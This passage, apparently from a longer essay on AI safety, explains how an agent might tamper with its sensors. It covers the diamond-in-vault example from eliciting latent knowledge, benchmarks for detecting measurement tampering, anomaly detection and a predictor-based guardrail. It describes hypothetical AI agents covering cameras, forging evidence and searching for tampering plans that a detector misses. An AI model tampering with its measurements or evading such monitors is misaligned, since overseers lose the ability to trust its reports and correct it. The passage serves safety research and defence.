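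Covers that stay on are also a problem because the robot can benefit from them repeatedly. If it passes ten people before anyone removes them, covering four cameras costs 4 + 10b, while ten detours cost 40. If b is zero, removing the gain would require either 40 cameras or someone to uncover the four after each trip.

Raising the cost of tampering can still be enough to deter a limited robot. Engineers only have to ensure that every way of tampering that the robot can foresee and carry out adds more to its costs than it removes. A cost of 0.1 per press was enough for Metoyer's agents. A robot that can't work a light switch, or has never learned what one does, won't plan to use it. Everitt and colleagues' doubt concerns agents of unlimited capability. But a robot with a better world model will find ways to tamper that add less cost, so engineers can't assume that a cost that deterred one version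 will deter the next.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for a way to detect tampering that doesn't depend on adding sensors. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and works much like LeCun's planner. A trained predictor uses the camera's recent images and a proposed sequence of actions to predict the video the camera will record. People rate some of these videos, another network learns to predict their ratings, and a search picks the actions whose video has the highest predicted rating. A plan too complicated for people to follow might swap the diamond for a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

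Christiano and colleagues would install extra cameras but not rely on them, because they think it is needlessly dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the AI that guards it. They point out that a predictor can only predict what a camera will show after someone tampers with it if its calculations account for the tampering. They want to train an extra output, called a reporter, that uses these calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

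Engineers could train the reporter on simple cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can be sure what happened. Let z be the predictor's internal state, v the predicted video and a the actions. Two very different reporters could then give the right answer every time:

- A **direct translator** computes T(z). It converts the predictor's own variables into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
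- A **human simulator** computes H(v, a). It works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

The translator T(z) and the simulator H(v, a) give the same answers whenever people aren't fooled, so correct training answers can't favour the translator. If the training answers contain human mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces them. Once a plan can fool people, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe, and the search can again score well by tampering with the camera. Cohen's agent faced the same ambiguity when the box and the camera had always matched.

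Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center want a training method that works in the worst case, so they test each proposal by trying to describe a plausible predictor on which it would fail. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the center's call for ideas after their report, says they had found such a failure for every method they had thought of, though the situations in which the methods fail may or may not come up in practice.

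A belief-based guardrail cost requires the probability that a person is present, which a good reporter could supply in the corridor. But a reporter can use only what the predictor represents. To predict what a covered lens will show, a world model has to represent the cover, or at least the command to apply it, but it doesn't have to represent the person. So the reporter may be able to reliably report that the lens is covered, yet have no basis for reporting whether anyone is there. That might be enough for a guardrail, since the robot could stop when the lens is covered.

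### Telling real results from fake ones

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested this easier task, in which a detector only has to judge whether good measurements are genuine, in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four datasets of texts, where each text has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In the "trusted" part of each dataset, the measurements always match the true answer. In the untrusted part, the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the true answer is negative. The detectors had to pick out these fake positives without seeing the true answers for that part.

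| Task | What the measurements check | Example of a fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three printed properties of a simulated vault | The diamond is gone, but altered code reports its properties | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Three ways to audit an AI's profits | The AI forges the bank's website | The best method beats the baselines but is far from perfect |
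| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | Unrelated instructions produce the same features | The best method beats the baselines but stays well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | A wrong program passes them all | No method beats the baselines |

The ceiling is the score of a detector trained on the true answers. The most successful method, "probing for evidence of tampering", works as follows:

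1. Fine-tune a language model to predict the measurements from the text.
2. Collect trusted examples, along with untrusted ones whose measurements disagree with each other. Disagreement suggests that something interfered with some of the measurements but not all.
3. Train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell these two groups apart.
4. Apply the classifier to examples in which every measurement is positive, and treat those that resemble the disagreeing group as suspicious.

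The method trains a detector on failed tampering so that it can recognize successful tampering. If an agent hacks only one of two cameras, the footage from the two no longer matches, which exposes the attempt. Redundant sensors can therefore provide training data for the detector as well as make tampering harder.

Roger and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a random genuine positive as more genuine than a random fake one, where 0.5 is chance. On the diamond task, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93. A classifier that looked for differences from the trusted positives scored 0.91, and a method that kept certain suspect examples out of part of the training scored 0.89. Roger and colleagues list four methods as close to the ceiling in a summary table, but write in the main text that none comes close.

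The detectors may also have relied on quirks of the diamond data, which came from 105 handwritten code templates. Replacing the programming keywords with random letters barely changed the scores, which suggests that the models mostly used patterns unrelated to their knowledge of code.

The failure on function correctness is less discouraging than it looks, because a wrong program that passes its tests hasn't interfered with them, so by the definitions used here it is gaming rather than tampering. Roger and colleagues note that neither this task nor text properties contains failed tampering that leaves strong evidence. They also note that the method can't tell who is tampering, which would matter in a real corridor. A robot that stops a child from taping over its lens might look as suspicious as one that applies the tape itself.

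### Later results

A related approach looks for unusual reasons behind a prediction rather than signs of tampering. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes learning why the predictor normally expects the cameras to show a diamond, then checking whether the same explanation covers a new case. Normally the cameras all show a diamond because it is there, but if someone has hacked them, something else must explain why they agree.

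The research group EleutherAI tested a simple anomaly detector on language models that it had trained to answer accurately when a prompt began with the name Alice, and by an unreliable rule when it began with Bob. The detector distinguished the two behaviours with an average score of 0.95 on the same scale, and close to 0.99 for models that had learned the difference well. This was probably easier than detecting tampering, because EleutherAI had trained the models to switch between two distinct ways of answering.

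Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for getting a language model to identify true statements when people can't supply answers for the difficult cases. The methods did worse on harder data. In one test, the model had to choose between two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, picked at random. In another, it had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Most methods picked up the most prominent feature, such as a statement's political leaning, and none worked reliably. Combining methods helped only partly.

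The test with the character's opinion is a small practical version of the human simulator, because a method can fail by reporting what somebody believes. Canavan and colleagues also trained methods on sets in which 99% or all of the examples were safe, then had them look for malicious computer commands. Again, none was reliable. A corridor robot that rarely tampered would produce equally lopsided records.

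### When the agent works against the detector

The fake positives in Roger and colleagues' data came from templates and GPT-4, and no agent had searched for examples that the detector would miss. An agent with a reason to avoid detection would be a harder test, which Roger and colleagues left to future work.

A planner can provide that test without any training. Roger and colleagues showed how to set a detector's threshold without the true answers, aiming to miss 5% of the fake positives, and the best diamond detector missed 3.8%. If a planner considered 1,000 tampering plans like these, about 38 would get through, and a longer search would find more. If the detector only added a penalty to the plans it flagged, the planner would choose whichever of the 38 had the lowest cost, as long as that was lower than the cost of honest work.

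Engineers could instead have the detector stop the robot and call for help at the first flagged plan. The planner would then probably set off an alarm long before it found a plan that the detector missed. This works only if the detector raises few false alarms and the agent has not learned to go straight to plans that pass.

Training an agent against a tampering detector can teach it to tamper undetected, as the REALab experiment with such a detector showed. Roger and colleagues point out that such an agent would also produce many examples of honest work and flawless tampering but few botched attempts, which their best detection method learns from. They suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a copy of the agent to tamper carelessly in a safe environment. Both remedies assume that careless tampering is similar enough to careful tampering for a detector trained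 on it to catch the careful kind.

If the detector reads the agent's own world model, engineers also have to keep the detector's penalty from training the encoder, as they do with the intrinsic cost. Otherwise, learning could erase the activations that reveal tampering. Keeping the detector out of training altogether is safer, but engineers who discard every agent it flags and copy the rest are still selecting for agents it misses. Decoupled approval avoids this problem by removing the gain from corrupting feedback, though a planner can still gain by covering a camera lens.

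### A predictor with no cost to lower

Even with all these safeguards, the agent would still tamper if it could do so easily and unnoticed. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a system without such an agent. Their "Scientist AI" has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. It doesn't choose actions to reach a goal. They intend it for scientific research, for safety research on more advanced AI, and as a guardrail that checks the actions other AIs propose.

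The incentive to tamper depends on a causal path from a decision, through the sensors, to a cost. A predictor's answers can affect the world, so removing its robot arm isn't enough to break this path. The path breaks if nothing that happens after an answer affects the predictor's training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this consequence-invariant training. Let D be a fixed set of data and Q(y | x) the predictor's probability for statement y in context x. Training pushes

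Q(y | x) towards P(y | x, D)

where P is the probability that Bayes' rule gives. The target depends on the data and on the prior beliefs built into P, and a covered camera next week can't change either.

The Scientist AI has this protection because it has to explain data it had no part in choosing. Prediction alone would not be enough. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box because it can choose actions that make its observations easier to predict.

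Training might still produce a predictor that pursues some goal by accident. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They assume that such predictors are rare among those that training could start from, and that consequence-invariant training doesn't directly favour them. Under these and other assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce one. The proof doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or people who misuse a sound predictor.

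The design also has to avoid the human simulator, since a system trained on ordinary text learns what people would say. Bengio and colleagues propose labelling most text as a claim that somebody made, and reserving plain factual statements for direct measurements, computations, proofs and hypotheses. Asking whether the diamond is in the vault would then be asking about the vault, not about anyone's opinion. The paper sets out what this labelling must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. Labelling alone also doesn't determine what a statement means to the predictor, so the ambiguity that Christiano and colleagues found could come back.

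### Objections to relying on a predictor

Predictions can change what happens, as in the 2025 paper's example of an election forecast that influences the result. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen in a world where the predictor doesn't exist or has no effect, and withholding answers that would do harm. That deals with a single forecast, but it doesn't settle how engineers should update the predictor. A guardrail that overestimates the danger of a storeroom would produce the hot stove effect. If a company keeps whichever version had the fewest recorded accidents, it selects for versions whose answers led to fewer records, including those that let robots cover their cameras. Consequence-invariant training rules out this selection, but a company under ordinary commercial pressure might find it hard to give up.

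A predictor used as a guardrail also depends on sensors. In the 2026 design, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing, and blocks the action when

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)) > α

Here p is the predicted probability of harm from acting, q is the predicted probability of harm from doing nothing, and α is a threshold that people set. If the predictor gives a 2% chance that the robot will hurt someone by driving on and a 0.2% chance that it will by staying put, the difference between the natural logs of p and q is about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 blocks the action.

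If the robot tapes up a photograph without the predictor's knowledge, the predictor can reach the wrong answer even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The 2026 paper's guarantee is relative to what the data support, and it requires that nobody has selected the data to mislead. A robot that tampers with the cameras supplying those data breaks this requirement. It has a reason to tamper because it still has its own cost to lower, and each blocked plan means a detour. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the predictor with varied and partly independent controls. In the corridor, that would mean at least giving the predictor cameras that the robot can't reach.

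*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) goes further and questions why anyone would use the untrusted system at all. It notes that, by Bengio and colleagues' own account, a guardrail has to be as intelligent as the system it checks. If so, the predictor serving as the guardrail would have similar abilities and probably cost about as much to run.

One objection is that a predictor doesn't carry out tasks. LeCun's design assumes that a useful system needs objectives. Bengio and colleagues allow that some tasks need an agent, but they would put the goal-directed part in ordinary code that people can inspect, and have the predictor check each action before the code carries it out.

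But if that code compares many possible actions and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, it is a planner again, with the predictor as its world model. Accurate predictions don't remove the incentive to tamper, because a planner can use an accurate forecast of what a covered camera will show to work out that covering it lowers the predicted cost. Engineers would still have to compute the guardrail cost from the predicted probability that someone is in the corridor, not from the forecast image.
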